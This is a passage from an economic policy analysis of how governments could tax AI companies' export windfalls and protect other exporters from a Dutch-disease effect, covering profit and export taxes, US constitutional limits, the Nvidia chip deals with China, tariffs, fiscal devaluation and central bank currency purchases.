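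Since the start of 2026, the United States has taxed much of what American companies earn from foreign customers at an effective 14% instead of 21%, partly to discourage them from moving patents and software abroad. A higher tax on AI exports might encourage such moves and so collect less than its rate implies. American companies can deduct the cost of most equipment at once, as under Norway's special tax. Unlike under that tax, they can also deduct most of their interest. Korinek and Lockwood point out that this combination can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy.

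Other countries' taxes could cut the revenue further. If Germany taxed American AI sales and the US government let companies subtract that tax from their US tax, part of the money for an American fund would go to Germany. Australia's mining tax had a similar problem. Companies subtracted state royalties from the tax, so states could raise royalties at the federal government's expense.

### Taxing shares, computing power and use

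A capital gains tax would apply to the income Angeloni has in mind. In the United States, though, people pay it only when they sell. Someone with $100 million of AI shares can borrow against them and spend the money without owing the tax, and heirs never pay it on gains made before they inherited. Foreign owners mostly pay nothing. The tax does fall on many of the people who cause the spending effect, since people often sell shares to buy something. It can also be limited to rent, as in Norway, which taxes individuals' returns on shares only above a risk-free rate.

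However, capital gains revenue is unreliable. Furman notes that the Federal Reserve's model is roughly symmetric, so if AI's stock market gains disappeared, their boost to the economy would reverse. Tax revenue from those gains would fall at the same time. A government that had saved the money could cope with this more easily than one that had promised it to voters.

A tax on computing power would raise money even from companies that make losses. At 10%, it would have cost Anthropic about $1 billion in the third quarter, or 6 cents per dollar of revenue, when the company was already losing 3 cents per dollar. Korinek and Lockwood regard it as a tax on ordinary capital, which discourages investment, so they give it only a secondary role while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They would rely on it more if AI systems came to own most capital and used that capital for their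 own purposes.

Their paper is about raising revenue and doesn't consider other exporters, who might see discouraging investment as an advantage. If companies built fewer data centres or moved some abroad, a foundry in Ohio would find it easier to get electricians and a grid connection. Taxing rent and saving the revenue wouldn't help it with either. But with fewer data centres, the country would lose some of the AI income.

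Taxes on use, such as a tax on each unit of text a model produces, fit Korinek and Lockwood's principles better, as long as they fall on consumers, not businesses. Governments could collect them through value added tax. But countries normally charge that tax where the customer lives and exempt exports, so an American usage tax collected this way would miss the foreign customers whose money causes Dutch disease. Taxing those customers too would amount to an export tax, which works differently.

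### Public funds that invest at home

Many people want a public AI fund for a different purpose from Norway's. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments buy shares in AI companies so that everyone benefits if AI makes capital much more valuable and labour less valuable. This may be a good way to share the gains, but it doesn't protect other exporters. If an American fund uses tax revenue to buy Nvidia shares from Americans, the sellers can spend the cash at home. A slump in AI would also reduce the fund's value and the government's tax revenue at the same time. To offset Dutch disease, the fund would have to buy foreign assets, preferably ones that don't depend on AI.

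South Korea's new fund does the opposite. Citing the rating agency Moody's, *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports that the fund plans to invest 5.7% of GDP over five years, almost all of it in high-tech industries such as chips and AI. That is about 1.1% of GDP a year for an industry that is already booming. Part of the money will leave the country because South Korean chipmakers import much of their equipment, but the rest adds to demand for local builders and engineers. Moody's also describes such projects as debt-funded, so the fund doesn't save the chip windfall.

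In late 2025, after tax revenue came in well above budget, Taiwan paid every resident NT$10,000 (about $320), at a total cost of roughly 0.8% of GDP. The payments probably increased the spending effect, because ordinary households spend more of an extra dollar than the companies and shareholders who had earned the money and were investing most of it abroad.

### The American deficit

For the United States, using AI tax revenue to borrow less would be simpler than saving it in a fund abroad. The federal government borrows almost $2 trillion a year, so if it put $100 billion of the revenue into foreign shares, it would have to borrow $100 billion more than if it used the money to cover existing spending.

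If the government reduces its deficit, it sells fewer bonds and interest rates fall a little. Foreigners then have less reason to buy dollars to invest in the United States, so the dollar weakens, which helps other exporters. But lower rates also encourage Americans to build houses, which uses some of the money at home. A dollar of deficit reduction therefore helps exporters less than a dollar the government invests abroad.

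The effect also depends on what shareholders would have done with the money. If an AI company would have kept its profit and its shareholders would have spent none of it, the tax reduces private saving by as much as it reduces public borrowing. But if shareholders expect to pay an additional $100 billion a year permanently, and shares are valued at 20 times yearly profit, their shares lose $2 trillion of value. Americans bear about $1.6 trillion of that loss. By McKay's estimate of 3 cents per dollar of stock wealth, American shareholders then spend $48 billion less a year. On these assumptions, the tax reduces spending by about half the revenue it raises.

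Reducing the deficit would also ease the pressure that high interest rates now put on other industries, even if AI exports never become large. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the meetings of euro area finance ministers, said that governments and large technology companies increasingly compete for the same resources, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces AI reckoning, Eurogroup president warns* (2026). Any tax rise or spending cut would reduce that competition, but a well-designed tax on AI rent would harm investment less than most other taxes.

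A government surplus may not stop a currency from rising during a technology boom. The US federal budget went from a deficit of more than 4% of GDP in 1992 to a surplus of more than 2% in 2000, yet the dollar rose strongly in the late 1990s because foreigners wanted American technology shares. The dollar might have risen further without the surplus, but the surplus wasn't enough to protect manufacturers.

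AI is also unlikely to shrink the deficit much without new taxes. A preliminary analysis by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which Bove also reports, found that AI could reduce deficits by $400 billion by 2035, about a fifth of one year's borrowing. Governments may also need to spend the money from an AI tax at home. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates what happens in an average rich country when AI replaces workers. Income moves from wages to profits, which most governments tax less, and some of the profits go to companies abroad. Over ten years, tax revenue is roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and falls by up to 15% in the least favourable one. The United States should do better than average because so many of the companies earning these profits are American. But if it also lost revenue from wages, Congress would find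 it hard to save the money from an AI tax.

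## Could export taxes, tariffs or tax relief protect other exporters?

A government that taxes AI profits may struggle to keep the money out of its budget. It could instead tax the booming sector's exports, tax imports, or lower taxes on struggling exporters. But if the currency floats, a policy that restricts imports or helps exporters sell more tends to raise its value, which offsets part of the benefit.

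### Taxing the booming sector's exports

Luiz Carlos Bresser-Pereira, a Brazilian economist and former finance minister, proposed an export tax against Dutch disease in 2008. In *Neutralizing the Dutch disease*, Bresser-Pereira (2020) gives the example of a country whose commodity exports hold its currency at 3.20 per dollar, when a well-run factory needs 4.00 per dollar to compete. The government taxes commodity exporters 0.80 for every dollar they earn. They now need 4.00 to cover their costs and the tax, and Bresser-Pereira expects the currency to weaken to that level. Commodity exporters then keep 3.20 after tax, as before. Factories don't pay the tax, so they keep 4.00, a quarter more than before.

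People who buy imports bear the cost, since a $500 phone goes from 1,600 to 2,000 in local money. Bresser-Pereira expects workers and investors to resist the tax because their incomes would buy less. He also proposes a table of tax rates, fixed by law, that rise and fall with commodity prices, so that no finance minister could set them at will.

The government can't spend the revenue at home, because the currency would then rise again. Bresser-Pereira says the tax won't work unless the money goes into a fund like Norway's. The economy of 100 supports this. After the boom, the booming sector produces 15. If it exports all of it, a 20% export tax raises 3, as much as the 60% windfall tax in the earlier example. Manufacturing shrinks by 4% if the government saves the 3 abroad, and by 10% if it gives the money to households. Bresser-Pereira credits the tax itself with weakening the currency,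 but in this example the currency is weaker only because the government saves the revenue abroad.

After its 2001 financial crisis, Argentina began taxing commodity exports to raise money. Bresser-Pereira credits the tax with reviving industry until 2007, when the government let the peso rise to hold down inflation. But the peso lost more than two-thirds of its value in 2002, which would have helped factories even without the tax.

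Bresser-Pereira (2023), in *New steps in the construction of New Developmentalism*, gave up on the export tax for Brazil because the country has too many commodity producers who would fight it. He still thinks it is the best remedy for oil exporters. AI is more like oil in this respect, since a few companies earn most of the income.

But the tax falls on revenue, which suits gas better than AI. A company that produces gas for 2 cents and sells it for 10 would pay 2 cents at a rate of 20%, and still make 6 cents of profit. Anthropic made at most 8 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue in mid-2026, so a 20% tax on its foreign sales would exceed its average profit on them. The company would probably raise its prices abroad, and some customers would switch to downloadable Chinese models.

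AI companies would also get little of the tax back through a weaker currency. AI services make up just over 1% of American exports, so taxing them would barely weaken the dollar. In a small country the currency might fall by a fifth, but that would reduce only the costs a company pays in local currency. If an AI company rents its computing abroad and has local costs of 30 cents per dollar of sales, the weaker currency would save it 6 cents, while the tax would take 20 cents.

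Foreign customers might pay part of an American export tax, because few companies elsewhere sell models as good. That would improve the United States' terms of trade. But American companies can't raise prices much without losing customers, because the best downloadable models are only about three months behind.

### What the American Constitution forbids

The United States can't tax exported goods because its Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." According to Jensen's *Export and Port Preference Clauses*, southern states insisted on this in 1787 because they supplied most of the country's exports and feared that Congress would use export taxes to attack slavery. In a 1996 case involving IBM, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ban also covers general federal taxes when they fall on goods in export transit.

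The ban probably doesn't reach AI subscriptions. Jensen reads "articles exported" as goods leaving the country. Courts have also struck down taxes on some services, but those services helped to ship goods. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Clause* (2012) lists cases on marine insurance, ship charters and shipping documents, and finds little guidance beyond them. When an insurer in Frankfurt uses Claude over the internet, no goods are shipped. An AI company could still argue that software is an article, especially if the customer receives a copy of the model.

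Congress also has legally safer options. A tax on a company's income from exports is not a tax on "articles exported", according to Justia's *Duties on Exports From States*. Jensen says Congress may also tax goods before they enter the export stream, for example through a windfall profits tax on minerals. By the same reasoning, a tax on all computing power in American data centres would probably be lawful, even though some of it serves customers abroad.

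A charge on exports can be an unlawful tax even if the government calls it a fee. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses the harbour. *The Export Clause* (Jensen, 2003) contrasts this with a 25-cent stamp on packages of export tobacco, which the Court upheld in 1876. Every package needed the same stamp whatever its size or value, and the money paid for fraud prevention.

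### The deal on chip sales to China

The American government has collected something very close to an export tax on AI hardware. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. According to the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, the Commerce Department approved the export licences two days after President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed on the payment. The center cites an estimate that the deal would raise about $2 billion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that other industries might follow, according to Fortune's *There's a small problem with Trump's export deal with Nvidia and AMD* (2025).

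A charge of 15% of revenue depends entirely on value, so it looks like the kind of charge the Court rejected in 1998. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's general counsel thought the charge was illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also thought the deal was probably unconstitutional but doubted that anyone would challenge it in court soon. The companies that pay have little reason to sue a government that can withhold their licences.

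The government chose a different legal form for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds, that Huang offered 15%, and that they settled on 25% (Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). To collect this share, Trump imposed a 25% import duty in January 2026 on certain advanced chips that are not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so the government can charge the duty when they pass through the United States on their way to China. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that importers can't reclaim this duty when they re-export the chips, as they often can with other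 duties.

This method would be hard to use for AI services, because a German insurer's subscription to Claude doesn't pass through customs or need an American licence for each purchase. The chip payments also do little for other exporters, because they are small and go into the federal budget instead of a fund abroad. The Commerce Department has approved sales of nearly 580,000 H200 chips. If Nvidia sold them all for $25,000 each, the duty would raise about $3.6 billion, or 0.01% of American GDP.

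The deal does show why Bresser-Pereira wanted the law to set the rate. Two men bargained over a rate that could have been anywhere between 15% and 50%. The Tax Policy Center warns that companies could use political influence to win exemptions that their competitors don't get.

### Tariffs and the currency

Tariffs protect factories that compete with imports, but they hurt factories that export. In 1936 the economist Abba Lerner showed that a uniform tax on imports changes relative prices in the same way as a uniform tax on exports. Economists call this Lerner symmetry. Suppose a country exports machines and imports furniture, and that a machine and a load of furniture each cost $100 on the world market:

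| | Price of a machine at home | Price of furniture at home | Loads of furniture per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 | $100 | 1.00 |
| 10% tax on imports | $100 | $110 | 0.91 |
| 10% tax on exports | $91 | $100 | 0.91 |

An import tariff and an export tax both make it more profitable to produce furniture and less profitable to produce machines, so workers move from machine factories to furniture factories. The American Constitution forbids export taxes but allows import tariffs, although they do the same harm to exporters.

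With a floating currency, a tariff does much of its harm to exporters through the exchange rate. When Americans import less, they need less foreign money, so the dollar rises. If a 10% tariff raises the dollar by 5%, imported furniture costs Americans about 5% more, and an American exporter gets about 5% less for a machine that sells for the same price in euros. If the dollar rises by 10%, imported furniture costs the same as before the tariff, so American furniture makers gain nothing, and the exporter gets about 9% less for the machine.

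A country's trade balance equals what it earns minus what it spends. Unless a tariff changes that difference, any fall in imports raises the currency until exports fall by the same amount. A gas company with 8 cents of rent on a 10-cent sale will keep exporting when the currency rises, so most of the fall comes from the exporters that Dutch disease was already hurting.

Lerner symmetry holds exactly only if the tax covers all imports, is permanent and leaves the trade balance unchanged. A temporary tariff can lead people to postpone purchases, and a government that uses the revenue to borrow less raises national saving. Other events can also hide the tariff's effect on the currency. When investors lost confidence in American policy in April 2025, the dollar fell despite the new tariffs. Exporters therefore did not face a stronger dollar, but many still paid more for imported steel and parts.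 The tariffs raised AI companies' costs less because much of their equipment was exempt.

Bresser-Pereira defends tariffs as part of a larger package. Brazil already had an average tariff of 45% when it added an equal subsidy for manufactured exports in 1967. Manufactured goods rose from 6% of its exports in 1965 to 62% by 1990. If Brazil had subsidized all exports and taxed all imports, the currency could have risen by the same percentage and cancelled the effect, but coffee growers got no subsidy. At an exchange rate of 3.20 per dollar, a 25% subsidy gives a factory 4.00 per dollar of exports while a coffee grower gets 3.20, the same as under the export tax.

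Brazil's record doesn't prove that the package caused the rise. The country had been industrialising since the 1930s, and a debt crisis in the 1980s forced it to export more. The policy would also be hard to copy today, because World Trade Organization rules ban most subsidies tied to exports of manufactured goods. Bresser-Pereira nonetheless recommends a new version for Brazil, with tariffs and subsidies that rise when commodity prices do.

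### Cutting other exporters' costs

A government can instead cut the payroll taxes that factories pay, since Dutch disease raises their labour costs. If every worker already has a job, though, the factories will use part of the money to bid for one another's workers and for those of restaurants, and wages will rise further. In the version of the economy of 100 in which people buy fewer services as prices rise, the boom raises wages by 4% relative to the price of factory goods, and manufacturing shrinks by 4%. The same equations give the effect of a payroll tax cut for factories alone:

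| Tax cut, as a share of factory wages | Rise in wages | Fall in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| 4% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% |

To offset a 4% rise in wages, the government has to cut payroll taxes enough to lower factories' labour costs by 10% before wages adjust, because 60% of the tax cut goes into higher wages. If wages are half the value of what factories produce, the tax cut costs about 1.6% of GDP a year, or a third of the windfall. In the original version of the example, people buy the 3 extra units of services at any price, so workers have to leave the factories to supply them. In that case no payroll tax cut could protect manufacturing, but saving the windfall abroad still would.

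Such a subsidy makes the country richer only if factories are worth more to the country than to their owners, and learning by doing is the main reason to think they are. Corden and Neary were sceptical. According to *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary*, Neary thought a shrinking manufacturing sector needed government help only if a country wanted factories for non-economic reasons, or if something such as rigid wages prevented a smooth adjustment. Corden said that a government determined to help should use temporary subsidies, ideally paid for by taxing the booming industry. He rejected tariffs and efforts to hold down the currency.

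By the earlier estimates, a country that loses a tenth of its manufacturing for ten years loses know-how worth 18% to 61% of one year's GDP, so losing 4% would mean losing about 7% to 24%. Ten years of the payroll tax cut would cost the budget about 16% of a year's GDP. Most of that is a transfer to factory workers and owners, so the country as a whole would lose much less than 16% and could come out ahead. But the estimates assume that learning raises factory productivity by 3% a year. Productivity growth in American factories was far lower in the 2010s, so the case for a subsidy is weak for American manufacturing in general and stronger for new industries that still have much to learn.

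A payroll tax cut also rewards every job equally, including jobs in mature industries where people have stopped learning much. Governments could instead offer an investment allowance or a research credit. An investment allowance makes machinery cheaper, and a factory can import machinery instead of competing for local workers. A research credit is better aimed at spreading knowledge, but it doesn't reward what people learn on the factory floor. AI companies also do so much research that they would collect a large part of any general credit. To help the lagging sector, the government would have to exclude them or cap the credit for each company.

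### Fiscal devaluation

Countries that can't devalue their currency sometimes imitate a devaluation with taxes, which economists call fiscal devaluation. The government cuts the payroll tax that employers pay and raises value added tax to replace the revenue. If the payroll tax falls from 20% of wages to 10%, a worker who earns 1,000 costs the employer 1,100 instead of 1,200. If labour is 60% of the cost of making a machine, the machine becomes 5% cheaper to make. The higher value added tax applies to imports but not to exports. Exports therefore become cheaper abroad and imports become more expensive at home, as they would after a devaluation.

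Germany, which uses the euro, did something similar in 2007. It raised value added tax from 16% to 19% and used part of the money to cut unemployment insurance contributions.

Fiscal devaluation helps exporters while the exchange rate is fixed and wages are slow to change. The advantage disappears once workers win raises that make up for higher prices. A floating currency can remove it sooner by rising. In 2016, US House Republicans proposed a 20% business tax that would have applied to imports but not exports. Its supporters expected the dollar to rise by 25%, which would have cancelled the effect on trade.

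Even with a fixed exchange rate, fiscal devaluation doesn't address the cause of Dutch disease. Restaurants and hairdressers get the payroll tax cut too, so once wages and prices have adjusted, services are as expensive relative to tradable goods as before. The policy can give exporters a few years to adapt to a boom, and it does little for AI companies because they have few employees. To use it, the United States would first have to introduce a national value added tax.

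### American tax rules that favour the boom

American tax law already gives companies a tax break for selling abroad. They can deduct a third of their qualifying income from foreign customers, which lowers the tax rate on that income from 21% to 14%. The 2025 tax law set this deduction and widened the income that qualifies. Companies previously had to exclude income equal to 10% of the value of their buildings and equipment, so exporters that owned a lot of these benefited less. The change helps data centre owners, but it also helps manufacturers.

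Ending the deduction for AI alone would change little. Chip designers and cloud companies earn perhaps $9 billion of profit from the $36 billion of AI services exports, and taxing that profit at 21% instead of 14% would raise about $0.6 billion a year. The higher rate would also give companies a reason to book more of the profit in Ireland. Ending the deduction for everyone would hurt the other exporters that the government wants to protect.

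The 2025 law also let companies permanently write off the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. This seems to favour AI, because AI companies buy so much equipment. But an immediate write-off is worth more for things that last a long time. The table assumes a tax rate of 21%, a discount rate of 6%, and deductions that a company would otherwise spread evenly over the years shown:

| Purchase of $1 million | Normal write-off period | Gain from writing it off at once |
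|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5 years | $22,000 |
| Factory building | 39 years | $125,000 |

Without the immediate write-off, servers would cost AI companies the equivalent of about 2% more, which would hardly slow data centre construction. A manufacturer would lose far more if it couldn't write off a new factory immediately. The 2025 law allows immediate write-offs for factory buildings only if construction starts before 2029, and it generally doesn't allow them for data centre buildings. Making the factory write-off permanent would therefore help other exporters more than ending the write-off for AI companies' servers.

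### Taxes in the customers' countries

Countries that buy AI services can also tax the windfall. France introduced a 3% digital services tax in 2019 and Britain a 2% tax in 2020. Both apply to the revenue large companies earn from local users, mainly through advertising, search, social media and online marketplaces, so they miss most AI subscriptions. If every buying country charged 3% on AI services as well, the tax would raise about $1.1 billion a year from the current $36 billion, and $72 billion from the additional $2.4 trillion in Hausmann and Velasco's forecast.

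For the AI company, a digital services tax is much like an American export tax, except that the revenue goes to the French government instead of the US government. If the company pays the tax out of profit, Americans have less to spend, so the spending effect is smaller. At the estimated 30 to 90 cents of lost sales per dollar of income, a $72 billion drop in income would spare other American exporters $22 billion to $65 billion in lost sales. But the United States would be $72 billion poorer, whereas it could have saved the revenue from its own export tax.

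American governments have responded to digital services taxes by threatening tariffs, and Canada dropped its tax in 2025 to keep trade talks going. If imposed, tariffs meant to protect the technology companies' profits would tend to strengthen the dollar, which would hurt other American exporters.

### Buying foreign currency

A central bank can help exporters without waiting for a tax law. It buys the dollars that the booming sector brings in, pays for them with newly created local currency, and invests them abroad. *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary* calls this the easiest and probably the most efficient remedy, and suggests saving the reserves for a slump.

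But people still have the windfall and can spend it. To prevent inflation, the central bank has to sell bonds, which takes the new money back out of circulation. If people buy the bonds instead of restaurant meals, the country is in effect saving the windfall abroad. If they spend the money, wages rise and exporters lose what they gained from the cheaper currency.

The bank also takes a risk with public money. If it buys $10 billion, earns 3% on the dollars and pays 4% on its bonds, it loses $100 million a year. If its currency later rises by 10% anyway, the dollars lose about $0.9 billion of their value in local money. The risk is greatest when the boom is permanent, because the currency then has to rise eventually.

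The Federal Reserve or the Treasury could buy euros and yen in the same way, but private flows, such as foreign purchases of American shares, would be far larger than any ordinary purchase. The United States also criticises other countries for holding their currencies down, and could expect them to retaliate if it did the same.

### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the measures from most to least useful to other exporters during a large AI export boom.

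| Measure | Effect on other exporters | In a small economy | In the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits, saved abroad | Large and lasting | Possible, if the companies don't leave | Lawful, but hard to save while the deficit is so large |
| Tax on exports, saved abroad | Large, but it may drive customers away | Possible for gas, risky for AI | Unlawful for goods, probably lawful for services |
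| Central bank purchases | Large at first, then weaker | Quick and practical | Too small to matter, and likely to provoke retaliation |
| Temporary relief for industries that are still learning | Moderate | Possible, if the government can pick them | Possible |
| Fiscal devaluation | Small and temporary | Useful only with a fixed exchange rate | Needs a national value added tax |
| Ending tax breaks for AI | Very small | Depends on existing tax law | Possible |
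| General tariffs | Harmful | Easy to impose | Easy to impose |

A small economy can combine the measures. Its central bank can buy foreign currency in the first months of a boom, while parliament passes a profit tax and sets up a fund. Temporary relief then needs to cover only the industries the country could not easily rebuild. The government should decide in advance when the relief ends, because companies will lobby to keep it.

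The United States has less reason to act on income from AI exports, which is still about 0.12% of its GDP. Its other exporters would gain more from a smaller federal deficit and a permanent write-off for factory buildings, which would help them whether or not AI exports grow. Politicians may still prefer tariffs, because furniture makers can see that a tariff protects them, while machine exporters hurt by the stronger dollar it causes are unlikely to blame the tariff.
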